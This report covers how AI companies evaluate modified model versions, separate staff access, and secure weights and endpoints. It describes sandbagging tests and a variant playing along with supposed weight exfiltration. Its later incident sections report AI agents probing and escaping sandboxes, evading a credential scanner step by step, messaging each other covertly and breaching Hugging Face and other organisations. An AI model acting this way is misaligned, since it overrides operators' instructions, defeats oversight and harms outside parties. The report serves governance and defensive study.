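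Anthropic names Opus 4.5 as the source of the reduced-refusal variant in the passage that introduces the assessments, but Opus 4.6 in the heading. Opus 4.6 is almost certainly right, because Anthropic compares the variant's behaviour with that of Opus 4.6 and treats Opus 4.6's alignment results as indirect evidence about the variant. The mix-up may have happened because a reduced-refusal version of Opus 4.5 was the investigator in the audit. A snapshot identifier would have prevented the confusion.

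Anthropic was mainly concerned that this variant might sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests, which would lead testers to underestimate how dangerous the ordinary model could be. Anthropic saw no clear sign of this. The variant refused almost nothing, even when instructed to refuse in its system prompt. It was much more lenient when grading other models' cooperation with harmful requests. It was also significantly more likely to play along with system prompts in which it had supposedly already copied its weights out of the company. Measures of deception and self-preservation rose modestly but stayed within the low range of recent Claude models. Anthropic concluded that there were mild causes for concern but little sign of severe or hidden problems.

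This evidence is fairly thin. Anthropic concedes that sandbagging is hard to test for directly in many fields. The variant also mentioned less often that it might be in a test, although Anthropic expects that it could still recognise tests about as well as before. Opus 4.6, which did the scoring, is closely related to the variant. Much of the reassurance comes from how staff use the variant. Anthropic does not generally use it in Claude Code or for ordinary advice, so it has fewer chances to sabotage anything. If engineers started writing everyday code with it, the assessment would no longer apply.

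Because of infrastructure limits, Anthropic used a simpler audit for Claude Gov, with different comparison models. Claude Gov cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse, sometimes beyond what Anthropic had meant to unlock. Measures of deception and sabotage changed little or not at all. Anthropic saw no specific reason to worry about sabotage, and it did not think the extra cooperation was very relevant because that part of its report was about models acting harmfully on their own.

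The evaluation of Claude Gov tested for sabotage, and an inventory should record it that way. For misuse by a person, the inventory lists security clearances and accredited networks as the protections, since Anthropic does not monitor usage. Anthropic also admits that its limited view of government use makes realistic testing harder.

### When a changed model can rely on an earlier evaluation

Repeating every test after every small change would be slow and would often teach the developer nothing. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) analysed Claude Opus 4 and set conditions under which the same analysis could be applied to later models. It found that Opus 4.1 met them. For Opus 4.8 in May 2026, however, Anthropic ran new evaluations before concluding that the model did not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model, according to the Opus 4.8 system card.

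The February report has a more specific rule for fine-tuning. Anthropic's starting assumption is that nearly every newly fine-tuned model needs a new alignment audit and capability assessment before wide use, inside or outside the company, because even a little fine-tuning can significantly change how a model behaves. It exempts a small "patch" to an evaluated model if the patch meets two conditions:

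- It uses less than 5% of the compute that went into fine-tuning the evaluated model.
- Anthropic has good reason to expect no substantial change in the behaviours that matter.

If fine-tuning the evaluated model took 1,000 units of compute, the patch must take fewer than 50. Anthropic's wording does not specify how to count a series of patches. The cautious reading is to add up all the fine-tuning since the last evaluation. Three patches of 20 units each would then total 60, or 6%, so the third would end the exemption even though it would qualify on its own.

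Anthropic suggests that a lighter audit might replace the full set of tests for a model that misses the exemption but comes from the same base model through similar training at a similar scale. This audit would consist of the automated behavioural audit, a review of the training data and SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing. Anthropic also accepts small-scale use before the assessment is complete, as long as people or monitoring systems meaningfully oversee any actions with real-world effects.

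The second condition matters more than the first, because compute is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour will change. Light fine-tuning removed almost all refusals from one model that Anthropic assessed, and it made Claude Gov more cooperative with misuse than the company intended. The rule also omits changes that need no fine-tuning, such as switching off a safety filter or connecting a model to the internet.

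### Three triggers for a new look

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) propose a scheme that covers the whole configuration. They object that governance rules use phrases such as "material change" without defining them, and would replace these phrases with three triggers, each with its own duty. They also score providers on how openly they report changes.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
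|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Full re-evaluation |
| Drift | A measurable change in general behaviour across a large set of prompts, such as how reliably the model keeps to a required output format | Update the documentation |
| Component | Any change to system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget per answer, or the tokenizer that splits text into units for the model | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

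One change can set off several triggers. Switching off a cyber classifier is a component change, which by itself requires only disclosure. But if the system then answers requests it used to refuse, the capability trigger applies too, and the provider must evaluate the system again.

Abraham and Bucknall intend their numerical thresholds only as illustrations and leave open which behaviours should count. They acknowledge that a provider could train a model to do well on the fixed prompts while its behaviour changes elsewhere. Changing the prompts regularly, or letting qualified outsiders keep a secret set, would reduce this problem but not remove it. Abraham and Bucknall designed the triggers for models that providers host for customers, but a developer can apply the same tests to versions that only its staff use.

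Two of these triggers depend on measurements, whereas Anthropic's exemption lets a developer skip the audit when it *expects* no substantial change. The people who made a patch will usually expect it to do only what they intended. A sensible policy would use the 5% rule to decide how much testing a patch needs, but still run a short, fixed set of prompts on every patch.

### A worked example with six versions

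Suppose a company releases a model called Heron 2 after a full evaluation. Fine-tuning it took 1,000 units of compute. The company runs every changed version on the same 500 dangerous requests, 50 of which concern biology. Heron 2 refuses 480 of the 500 (96%), including 49 of the 50 about biology. The company decides in advance to re-evaluate any version whose refusal rate falls by more than 3 percentage points overall or more than 10 points in any one subject.

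| Version | Change | Fine-tuning compute | Users | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 2 | None | Baseline of 1,000 units | Public | Covered |
| Heron 2 Tables | Fine-tuning to fix badly formatted tables | 10 units (1%) | Public | Covered, with updated documentation |
| Heron 2 Service | Fine-tuning to be more obliging to customers | 20 units (2%) | Businesses | Not covered |
| Heron 2 Test | Fine-tuning to refuse less | 30 units (3%) | Twelve testers | Testing only |
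| Heron 2 Shield | Cyber classifier off | None | Vetted security firms | Needs an evaluation for this use |
| Heron 3 checkpoint | New, more capable model | Rule does not apply | Staff | Needs a full evaluation before wide use |

Heron 2 Tables refuses 478 of the 500 requests, two fewer than before, with no change in biology. The drop of 0.4 points is within sampling error, because the standard error of a 96% score on 500 prompts is about 0.9 points. The patch changed how the model formats its answers, as intended. That change sets off the drift trigger, so the company updates the documentation and keeps relying on the original evaluation.

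Heron 2 Service is the dangerous case. It used only 2% of the original fine-tuning compute, and the engineers trained it on polite conversations about refunds and deliveries, so they had no particular reason to expect trouble. But it refuses only 455 of the 500 requests, or 91%, and that 5-point drop already exceeds the limit. It refuses just 25 of the 50 biology requests, so its refusal rate in that subject has dropped from 98% to 50%. The company has to re-evaluate this version or abandon it. It could also go back to the evaluated weights and ask for a friendlier tone in the system prompt, which would be a component change that the company would log and check against the same 500 requests.

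Heron 2 Test also passes the compute test, but it is meant to refuse less, so nobody could claim to expect unchanged behaviour from it. Its entry lists the twelve testers and approves the model only for their work.

Heron 2 Shield has exactly the same weights as the public model, so a rule about fine-tuning would not cover it. The company can reuse evidence about tendencies that come from the weights, as well as its measurements of hacking ability if testers made them with the classifier off. It still has to decide whether it is acceptable for these particular firms to have that ability, and how it will monitor them.

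No earlier evaluation covers the Heron 3 checkpoint. A few engineers can try it on real work while the tests are running, as long as someone oversees what it does. Once the whole engineering department relies on it every day, the use is no longer small-scale, and the company needs a completed evaluation.

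## Dividing staff and approval powers

In the Heron example, twelve testers are allowed to use the version that refuses less. Someone has to choose them and remove their access when the work ends. If the head of the testing team does both, and also decides whether the public model has passed its tests, the separation depends on one person's judgement and honesty.

Accountants use segregation of duties, the rule that no one person controls every step of a risky transaction. An employee who requests a payment can't also approve it, and someone else checks the books later. At an AI company, the rule means nobody approves their own request to use a restricted version or to move a model closer to release. The rule helps even when everyone is honest, because a team that has spent months on a model tends to read an unclear test result in the model's favour.

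A company might divide the main decisions like this:

| Decision | Who asks | Who decides | Who checks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a reduced-refusal variant | Tester or researcher | Access officer outside the applicant's team | Security staff |
| Judge the test results | Team that built the model | Evaluators with their own reporting line | Outside testers |
| Move from research to internal use | Research team | Safety reviewer and an executive with no stake in the project | Board committee |
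| Release to customers or the public | Product team | Safety reviewer and senior executive | Board committee |
| Stop a deployment | Anyone | One safety officer on duty | Review group, afterwards |
| Restart it | Team that runs the model | Two people who did not ask for the restart | Board committee |

### Who may use a reduced-refusal variant

Testers and some researchers who study safeguards need this variant, but an engineer doesn't need it just to avoid refusals. Each request should name the snapshot, the task and an end date. The applicant's manager is a poor choice to approve it, since the manager's project may depend on the access.

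The *AI Safety Index* (2025), a comparison of AI companies' safety practices by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, surveyed companies about such limits. Two said they gave helpful-only access only to staff who applied with a legitimate research need, and only for a limited time. One of them also said it kept logs of all internal use for at least 30 days. OpenAI ticked none of the listed safeguards and referred to its Preparedness Framework. The survey did not test the companies' answers.

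None of the answers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) mentions time-limited access. But the index includes answers on internal deployment for only two companies, so this is weak evidence that practice has changed.

An end date for access is useful only if the system enforces it. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the company's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting work and asked for it to be removed when she no longer needed it. The IT department failed to remove it, and she later opened a sensitive message by accident. This is only one side's account, and it concerns email, but the same lapse could leave a tester with access to a helpful-only model long after a project ends. Access should therefore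 expire unless someone renews it.

Outside testers need the same limits, but the developer may see less of what they do. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it does not log outside testers' inputs and outputs during testing before release. OpenAI offers outside testers a no-retention option where technically possible. These policies protect the testers' methods, but the developer can't use its logs to check whether they kept to the approved task, so it has to rely more on choosing the right people and ending their access on time.

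### Information barriers in banks

Banks have long separated staff who advise companies from staff who trade shares. A bank may advise a company on a secret takeover while its traders buy and sell that company's shares. To stop the traders from profiting from the secret, the bank puts advisers on a "private side" and traders on a "public side", with separate offices, systems and supervisors. A compliance unit keeps a list of who knows about each deal. If the bank needs a trader's help with a deal, the unit approves a "wall crossing" and the trader stops trading that company's shares.

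In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), Brewer and Nash turned this practice into a rule that a computer can enforce. Every file *o* belongs to a dataset *D(o)*, usually one client's files. Every dataset belongs to a conflict class *C(o)*, a group of clients who compete with one another. An employee may read file *o* only if, for every file *o′* that the employee has already read:

*D(o′) = D(o)* or *C(o′) ≠ C(o)*

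A new employee can open any client's files, but after that can't open files from that client's competitors. Each new file must come from the same client as an earlier one, or from a client in a different conflict class.

The rule for writing is stricter. An employee may write to a file only if they are allowed to read it and have not read an unsanitised file from any other dataset. Sanitised files, which no longer reveal whose information they contain, are exempt.

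Suppose Mina works at the company that makes Heron 2. The company divides its Heron 2 files into two datasets within one conflict class. The restricted dataset holds Heron 2 Test's weights and outputs, and the public dataset holds the released model's settings. Billing records are in a different class.

On Monday, Mina reads some of Heron 2 Test's outputs. On Tuesday, she asks to open the public model's routing rules, and the system denies the request because the rules and the outputs are in the same class but different datasets. She may read the billing records but not write to them, because she could paste a dangerous answer into a file that a colleague on the public side might open. She can still send that colleague a sanitised summary, such as the variant's refusal rate.

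The rule is too strict for an AI company in one respect, because it permanently bars people for access they once had. A banker who moves to the trading desk still knows the secret, but Mina can't memorize a model's weights. Once she has lost her access and the company has checked that she kept no copies, there is much less reason to bar her from the public side for good. A sensible version would forbid her from holding both kinds of access at once. She may still remember jailbreaks or details of weapons chemistry, so vetting matters whichever side she is on.

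### How well the barriers have worked

The evidence from finance is mixed. Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012), in *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*, used American trading data from 1997 to 2002 and found little sign that investment banks or their clients traded on secrets from the banks' advisory and lending work. But Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2022), in *Know Your Customer*, found that banks in Germany that lent to a company tended to build up profitable positions in its shares in the two weeks before major news, even when the news was unscheduled.

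The best-known failure had more to do with pay and pressure than with leaked files. In 2003, ten firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle allegations by American regulators that investment bankers had influenced their supposedly independent share analysts. The analysts had reason to praise companies whose business the bankers wanted. The settlement required separate reporting lines and barred the firms from basing analysts' pay on investment-banking revenue.

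Those changes helped only partly. In *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (2009), Kadan, Madureira and colleagues found that analysts whose firms did business with a company were no longer more likely to rate it optimistically, but were still reluctant to rate it pessimistically. AI evaluators are in a similar position when they judge a model their employer wants to sell, so who sets their pay and promotions probably matters as much as which files they can open.

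Barriers also fail because firms don't enforce them. In 2024, Morgan Stanley agreed to pay more than $249 million over leaks about large share sales. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the bank had failed to stop staff on its private side from discussing some of the sales with traders on its public side.

Researchers can look for leaks in finance because suspicious trades show up in market data. But if an engineer at an AI company quietly uses a helpful-only model for ordinary work, the only trace may be in the company's own records.

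### Who evaluates and who approves

The people who evaluate a model should not answer to the person responsible for launching it. Accounts differ on how OpenAI arranges this. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

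TNW gives a fair argument for spreading the work out: specialists then sit close to the engineers whose systems they assess, while a central team's warnings are easy to ignore. But with several owners, a risk that spans two subjects can more easily be missed. If the specialists really do report to the head of safety, they keep some independence wherever they sit.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides approval among three groups. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the advisory group.

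The committee is further from the product teams. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* describes it as an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Its weakness is that company leaders brief it on safety evaluations for major releases, and so influence what it hears about their own decisions. Members with technical knowledge can ask harder questions. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano is also a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm.

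Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company that elects some of its directors. In October 2024, Anthropic had made Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, which put one of the company's research leaders in charge of reviewing the results of that research. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, the best grade of the nine companies, but criticised it for weakening its commitments to pause.

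Google DeepMind described two internal groups in April 2025. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, which the chief operating officer co-chairs, reviews projects against the company's AI principles. Its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, recommends safety measures for very advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute says it remains unclear which internal body can halt a deployment independently of executives.

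### Approving the move to internal use

Companies differ most over what a model must pass before staff use it widely. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey distinguished "development access", for teams testing or developing a model, from "broad deployment", for normal use by many teams. One company finished its outside safety tests before broad internal deployment, and another finished them only afterwards. In another answer, a company said it tested for cyber-offence, scheming and awareness of being tested before broad deployment.

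The companies' answers on internal risk rules differed just as much. One company had no formal requirements for internal use, while another required the same effort as for a public release. OpenAI cited its rule on extra safeguards for models with "Critical" capability and said it had no such models.

By the 2026 survey, OpenAI had become more concerned. It wrote that a model with strong cyber skills could plausibly succeed if it tried to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research, and that it was speeding up work on safeguards for internal use. A reasoning model already monitored its standard internal coding agents, reading their full conversations and the commands they ran. The institute still told OpenAI to assess the risks before broad internal use instead of afterwards. OpenAI's safety review, as described in November, takes place before staff use a model, which is a step toward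 meeting that recommendation.

Stix and colleagues propose giving staff different levels of access to internally used models, according to need and possibly security clearance. They also propose an Internal Deployment Team and a separate oversight board to supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the rules. This would be a good safeguard at a company that uses its best models internally for months, provided that the board has the power to reject those decisions.

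### Who can stop a deployment

OpenAI's *Control Room*, a system announced in November 2026, can stop any research job that uses a model. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each job gets an identification number, which it presents with every request for model output. Once a person or monitoring system stops the job, the servers refuse its requests. They also refuse all requests if Control Room itself fails. Research jobs that run models as agents must have an approved safety case, so the power to stop these jobs is tied to an earlier decision to allow them.

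The servers can take up to 35 seconds to cut off a job because they briefly store earlier permissions. That delay begins only once someone decides to act, so if a company needs an hour to find the right executive, the job keeps running for that hour too. One trained person on duty should be able to stop a deployment without asking for approval. Restarting should take two people, because a mistaken restart could let a dangerous model keep running, while a mistaken stop usually wastes some computing time and annoys people.

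Staff who have the authority to stop a model also have to feel safe using it. Korbak and colleagues say that their dismissal, and the unclear rules around it, left their former coworkers afraid to speak. If this is right, some staff may hesitate to stop a model.

### Staff who work on both sides

A strict division would hinder some of the most useful safety work. To learn how much the safeguards achieve, a researcher has to compare the helpful-only variant with the released model, which the Brewer–Nash reading rule would forbid. The company could let a few named researchers read outputs from both sides but change neither model. This exception would relax the reading rule but keep the writing rule, which does more to protect the public.

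Infrastructure engineers are harder to divide because they run the servers for every version. Similarly, some senior managers, lawyers and compliance staff at banks sit "above the wall" and see both sides. An AI company can keep the number of these engineers small and let them maintain the machines without permission to query the restricted models. If the company also requires a second person's approval to move weights between sides, one careless engineer is less likely to undo the separation.

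Some companies have too few people for separate teams. In 2025, the Chinese developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had 20 to 30 technical staff working on safety, including its post-training team, which shapes how models behave. A company with so few safety staff can still make sure that the person who trained a model version doesn't approve its test results. It could also ask a board member or an outside specialist to approve the riskiest requests.

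Too much secrecy also causes problems. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures were so "siloed" that they could never really tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. Barriers should limit who can use and change restricted models, but all staff should be able to read the rules, who approves requests, and the reasons for past decisions.

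### Giving AI agents a side

An access policy now has to cover more hours of work by AI agents than by employees. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so a company can't expect employees to notice every time an agent crosses a barrier.

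Letting an agent use the account of the person who started it, though convenient, gives the agent every permission that person has. If Mina were one of the few researchers allowed to read outputs from both sides, an agent on her account could also read them and copy them from one side to the other far faster than she could. Each agent should have its own identity, one assigned side, an end date and only the permissions its task requires.

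The company also has to record which model each agent runs on. If an agent built on the Heron 3 checkpoint can edit the public model's routing rules, an uncleared model can change what customers receive, even if the employee who started the agent has every necessary approval.

Agents suit the Brewer–Nash rule better than people do in one way. A new session with no stored memory has read nothing, so the company can assign it to either side. But if agents share notes or message one another, a new session can pick up restricted material within seconds, so the company also needs to assign shared memory to a side.

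Agents should not approve one another's requests. If one copy of a model requests access and another copy grants it, both have the same weights and may well make the same mistakes. An agent can check that a form is complete or flag access that is about to expire, but a named person should make the decision and be accountable for it.

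## Separating credentials, networks and model weights, and how that has failed

Once a named person has approved a user's access to a model version, the company's computers must let that user in and keep everyone else out. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten controls that protect the weights of models the company considers dangerous enough to need stronger security. Anthropic designed these controls to stop most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. A developer can also use them to keep its model versions apart, but they are better at stopping model theft than misuse.

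### Checking who is asking

People and programs prove their identity with credentials, such as passwords or digital keys. Anthropic's staff log in with hardware security keys, small devices that respond only to the genuine website, so a fake login page is much less likely to work. The keys can't stop an employee who logs in properly and then misuses their access.

Anyone using a privileged cloud account at Anthropic must log in again every hour, so a stolen session stops working within an hour. The permission itself still needs an end date, because otherwise a tester whose project has finished could keep logging in. An hour is also a long time for an AI agent, which can try far more in it than a person could.

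A name in a record is much weaker proof of identity than a credential. VentureBeat reports that a self-spreading program attacked software projects in May 2026 and signed some of its code changes with a made-up Claude identity to get past code review. A company that gives every agent its own identity also has to verify the credential behind the name before trusting the agent's work.

### Requiring a second approval and an approved device

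At Anthropic, a second employee has to approve requests for access to weights and other sensitive resources. This prevents an intruder with one stolen account, or a single dishonest engineer, from getting the weights alone. Two employees can still get them by colluding, and one employee can if a colleague approves requests without reading them.

People who approve requests may become careless. Anthropic employees usually have to approve an unfamiliar command before the company's coding tool runs it, and the company found this review weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. It thinks employees have become less cautious because almost nothing they review is malicious. Approving access to weights is a different task, but the same habit could develop if requests arrive all day. A company can keep the second approval meaningful by making requests rare and specific.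 An officer who gets three requests a month for Heron 2 Test can ask about each one.

Three further controls apply to devices and networks. Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to systems containing weights. Only approved software can run on employees' devices. Systems also reject operations on sensitive resources from outside approved networks, even when the credentials are valid, so a thief can't simply use a stolen password from home.

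These rules don't prevent an attack from an approved laptop on an approved network. They also do little about AI agents, which already run on the company's machines. A list of approved software can't restrain an agent much if one of the approved programs runs whatever code the agent writes.

### Keeping weights where they belong

Network segmentation divides a company's network into zones, so that an intruder who gets into a less sensitive zone can't easily move to a more sensitive one. A company could put the reduced-refusal variant in one zone and the public model in another. The weak points are the services that both zones need, such as login or software installation. An attacker who takes over one of these may be able to reach both zones.

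Anthropic's storage controls prevent anyone from writing weights outside its security perimeter. Separating versions requires a narrower rule, because a perimeter rule would let an engineer copy Heron 2 Test from its own servers to a shared cluster within the company. The company needs a separate storage location for each restricted version and should let only that version's servers read from it.

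Limiting the speed of outbound transfers slows the theft of model weights and gives security staff more time to notice it. Anthropic describes its weights as multi-terabyte files. Copying two terabytes takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but about 44 hours at a limit of 100 megabits per second. The limit doesn't protect small files, such as a password or a set of instructions for making a weapon, which a thief can still copy in under a second. A reduced-refusal variant may also exist as a fairly small file of changes to the released weights. A thief could copy that file quickly too, but couldn't use it without the original weights.

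The tenth control is central monitoring, which collects security records from across the company and flags unusual patterns. It can catch what the other nine miss, but only if someone understands the alert and acts on it. OpenAI's staff failed to do so several times in the summer of 2026.

### Giving each version its own endpoint

Someone can usually misuse a restricted version by sending it questions, without having its weights. To limit who can do this, a developer can give each version its own endpoint, the address where software sends requests for a model, that accepts only that version's credentials. If an engineer then mistakenly routes the public product's requests to Heron 2 Test, the endpoint rejects them because the product has the wrong credentials. Customers see an error message instead of answers from a model that rarely refuses.

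A cheaper design uses a single endpoint and a setting on each account that decides which filters apply. One wrong setting can remove the filters for a member of the public while everything appears to work normally. This kind of gap can last a long time. Anthropic's contractor chats went without biology filters for eleven months.

A separate endpoint can't detect unapproved work by an authorised tester or stop the tester from pasting a model's answer into an email.

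### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic states that its controls do not cover state attackers with new methods of attack, about ten other groups with similar resources, or "sophisticated insiders". It uses this last term for anyone inside the company, regardless of skill, who has continuing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access to them.

That definition probably includes many of the engineers who run the servers, and they could most easily move a restricted version to the wrong place. The controls may slow them down, since two-person approval applies to them too, but the list doesn't prove that a determined engineer would fail. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting that defending against such people would take more investment in security than it has made so far. Other developers should state their exclusions just as plainly.

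AI agents don't fit well into either group. They run inside the perimeter with credentials the company issued, but nobody hired or vetted them. They caused most of the failures described below.

### Shared servers or separate sites

Logical separation uses software rules to keep apart several versions that share the same machines and network. Physical separation gives the restricted version its own machines, with few or no connections to the others. Claude Gov, which runs on Amazon's classified clouds, comes close to physical separation.

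| | Logical separation | Physical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Depends on every shared service and setting | A wrong setting in the public service can't expose the model, but people can still carry data across |
| Cost | Low at first, because versions share machines, but monitoring adds to it | High, because the company duplicates machines, staff and updates |
| Ease of audit | The auditor can reach everything but has many rules to check, and they change often | There are few connections to check, but the auditor may need a clearance to see inside |

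Physical separation is stronger, but it can also prevent the developer from seeing how its model is used. Anthropic did not monitor Claude Gov's use in February, so an auditor could have confirmed that the model was on separate machines without learning anything about what people did with it.

The usual objection to cutting AI data centres off from outside networks is the overhead. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* cites former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler's view that it would be heavy. But strong logical separation also has substantial overhead. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used.

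The choice can differ from version to version. Heron 2 Test has twelve users and needs few connections, so a handful of separate machines would be enough. The Heron 3 checkpoint is a poor candidate for isolation because staff want to use it on the company's code, and cutting off that access would remove most of the benefit.

### Vetting outside users

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives security specialists more help than the public gets. According to ice-ice-bear (2026), a technology blog, it had three tiers in May:

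- GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, for everyone.
- GPT-5.5 with relaxed filters, for verified users doing defensive work such as analysing malicious software.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, for authorised attacks on systems in order to test them.

OpenAI verifies users' identity and trustworthiness before relaxing the filters. It first offered GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview to people defending critical infrastructure. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, followed on November 5, according to OpenAI's *Safety* news page. Anthropic vets users manually before exempting them from the classifiers that block dangerous biology and chemistry.

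In the middle tier, users keep the ordinary model and OpenAI relaxes the filters for them, so the separation depends on account records. Suppose a bank's security team gets this access and the bank also runs a customer-service chatbot on GPT-5.5. If the permission covers the whole bank, its customers could end up talking to a chatbot with relaxed filters, so the permission should be tied to one project's credentials. The top tier is easier to keep separate because the restricted version has its own name, and the developer can also give it its own endpoint.

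A developer can vet an organisation thoroughly and still know little about the people who will use the model there. Each organisation that received Mythos Preview had to decide which employees could use it and remove their access when they left. An application for access should therefore name the users and the systems they have permission to test, as well as the task and an end date. The developer should repeat the check before renewing access, because the organisation's staff and work will have changed.

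### OpenAI's long-task model

An unreleased model for long tasks, which had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, got through its sandbox and posted its benchmark results on GitHub. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on Slack, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions, which called for a public post. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox before it found one, whereas earlier models had given up at the same point.

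OpenAI closed the post quickly, but several people competing on the same benchmark had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite the method. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing at the time. A dangerous leak would have been just as hard to undo. Transformer points out that the public learned about the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

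In another case, the model got around a scanner that had blocked it from using a credential. OpenAI's approval system checked actions one at a time, so each step could look acceptable even though the whole sequence would not have been approved. After the pause, OpenAI added a monitor that checks the entire session and can halt it until the user reviews it. OpenAI also trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks.

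OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of past sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more than the old safeguards had, and OpenAI judged the misses low in severity. In one miss, the model explored other machines belonging to the employee it was working for, then tried and failed to get into colleagues' machines. Access within one employee's account was much less restricted than access between employees, which is a good reason to give an agent only the permissions its task requires.

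### The July attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI first said that the July attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", both with reduced cyber refusals for testing. It later called the second model an internal prototype that it had never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names this model Internal Model 1 and attributes most of the activity to it. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol involved in the attack had fewer safeguards than the one released to the public.

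The network isolation around the test failed. The sandboxes had no general internet access, but they could reach an internal service for installing software, which was connected to the internet. Agents exploited flaws in the service to reach outside systems. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant most of them to work alone.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this:

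| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and an internal team notices |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after the service crashes |
| July 8 | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service, and agents regain internet access the same day |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
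| July 19 | A new alert leads to a full investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |

An internal team saw some of the behaviour within days of the first internet access, but about eight weeks passed before OpenAI understood it. The people who handled the July 5 incident didn't know how important the agents' messages were. They repaired the service and let the tests resume. On-call staff had also looked at the June alert and decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

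The Next Web reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets and took administrator control of a research cluster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also reached systems belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and an account at another service. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its own customers' data.

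The test's design encouraged agents to persist. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the attack. Agents that couldn't solve a task legitimately kept looking for other ways to get the answer.

OpenAI had also removed more protection than the test needed. Testers have to reduce refusals to measure hacking skill, but they can still watch what the model does. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning but did not run them on these evaluations. It also left out the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in ChatGPT. When it added these in a later experiment, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure dropped by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. There is a case for leaving out the instructions and software, since they might interfere with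 a test of hacking ability, but not running the monitors is much harder to defend.

OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted Internal Model 1 and restricted researchers' access to it, according to Fortune (2026). The company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, and restarted jobs only after checking them. According to its August statement, OpenAI also made longer-term changes, requiring stronger sandboxes for code that models write, removing shared services that might be vulnerable, and cutting back permanent permissions. It designed its new network controls so that breaking into one service would no longer be enough to reach the internet.

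Monitoring now covers all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI's staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a better rule than the one on-call staff apparently followed in June, because it requires a pause when staff are unsure.

### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic and Irregular

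The three Claude models that broke into outside organisations faced fewer barriers. In one case, an outside evaluator had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The models were also running without their usual cyber safeguards.

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and dates the earliest faulty test to April. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on July 30, at least three months after that test. The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests.

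Anthropic responded by pausing some training and reassigning staff. According to Axios, each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work. This condition is sensible because a fixed end date would let a team go back with the problem unsolved.

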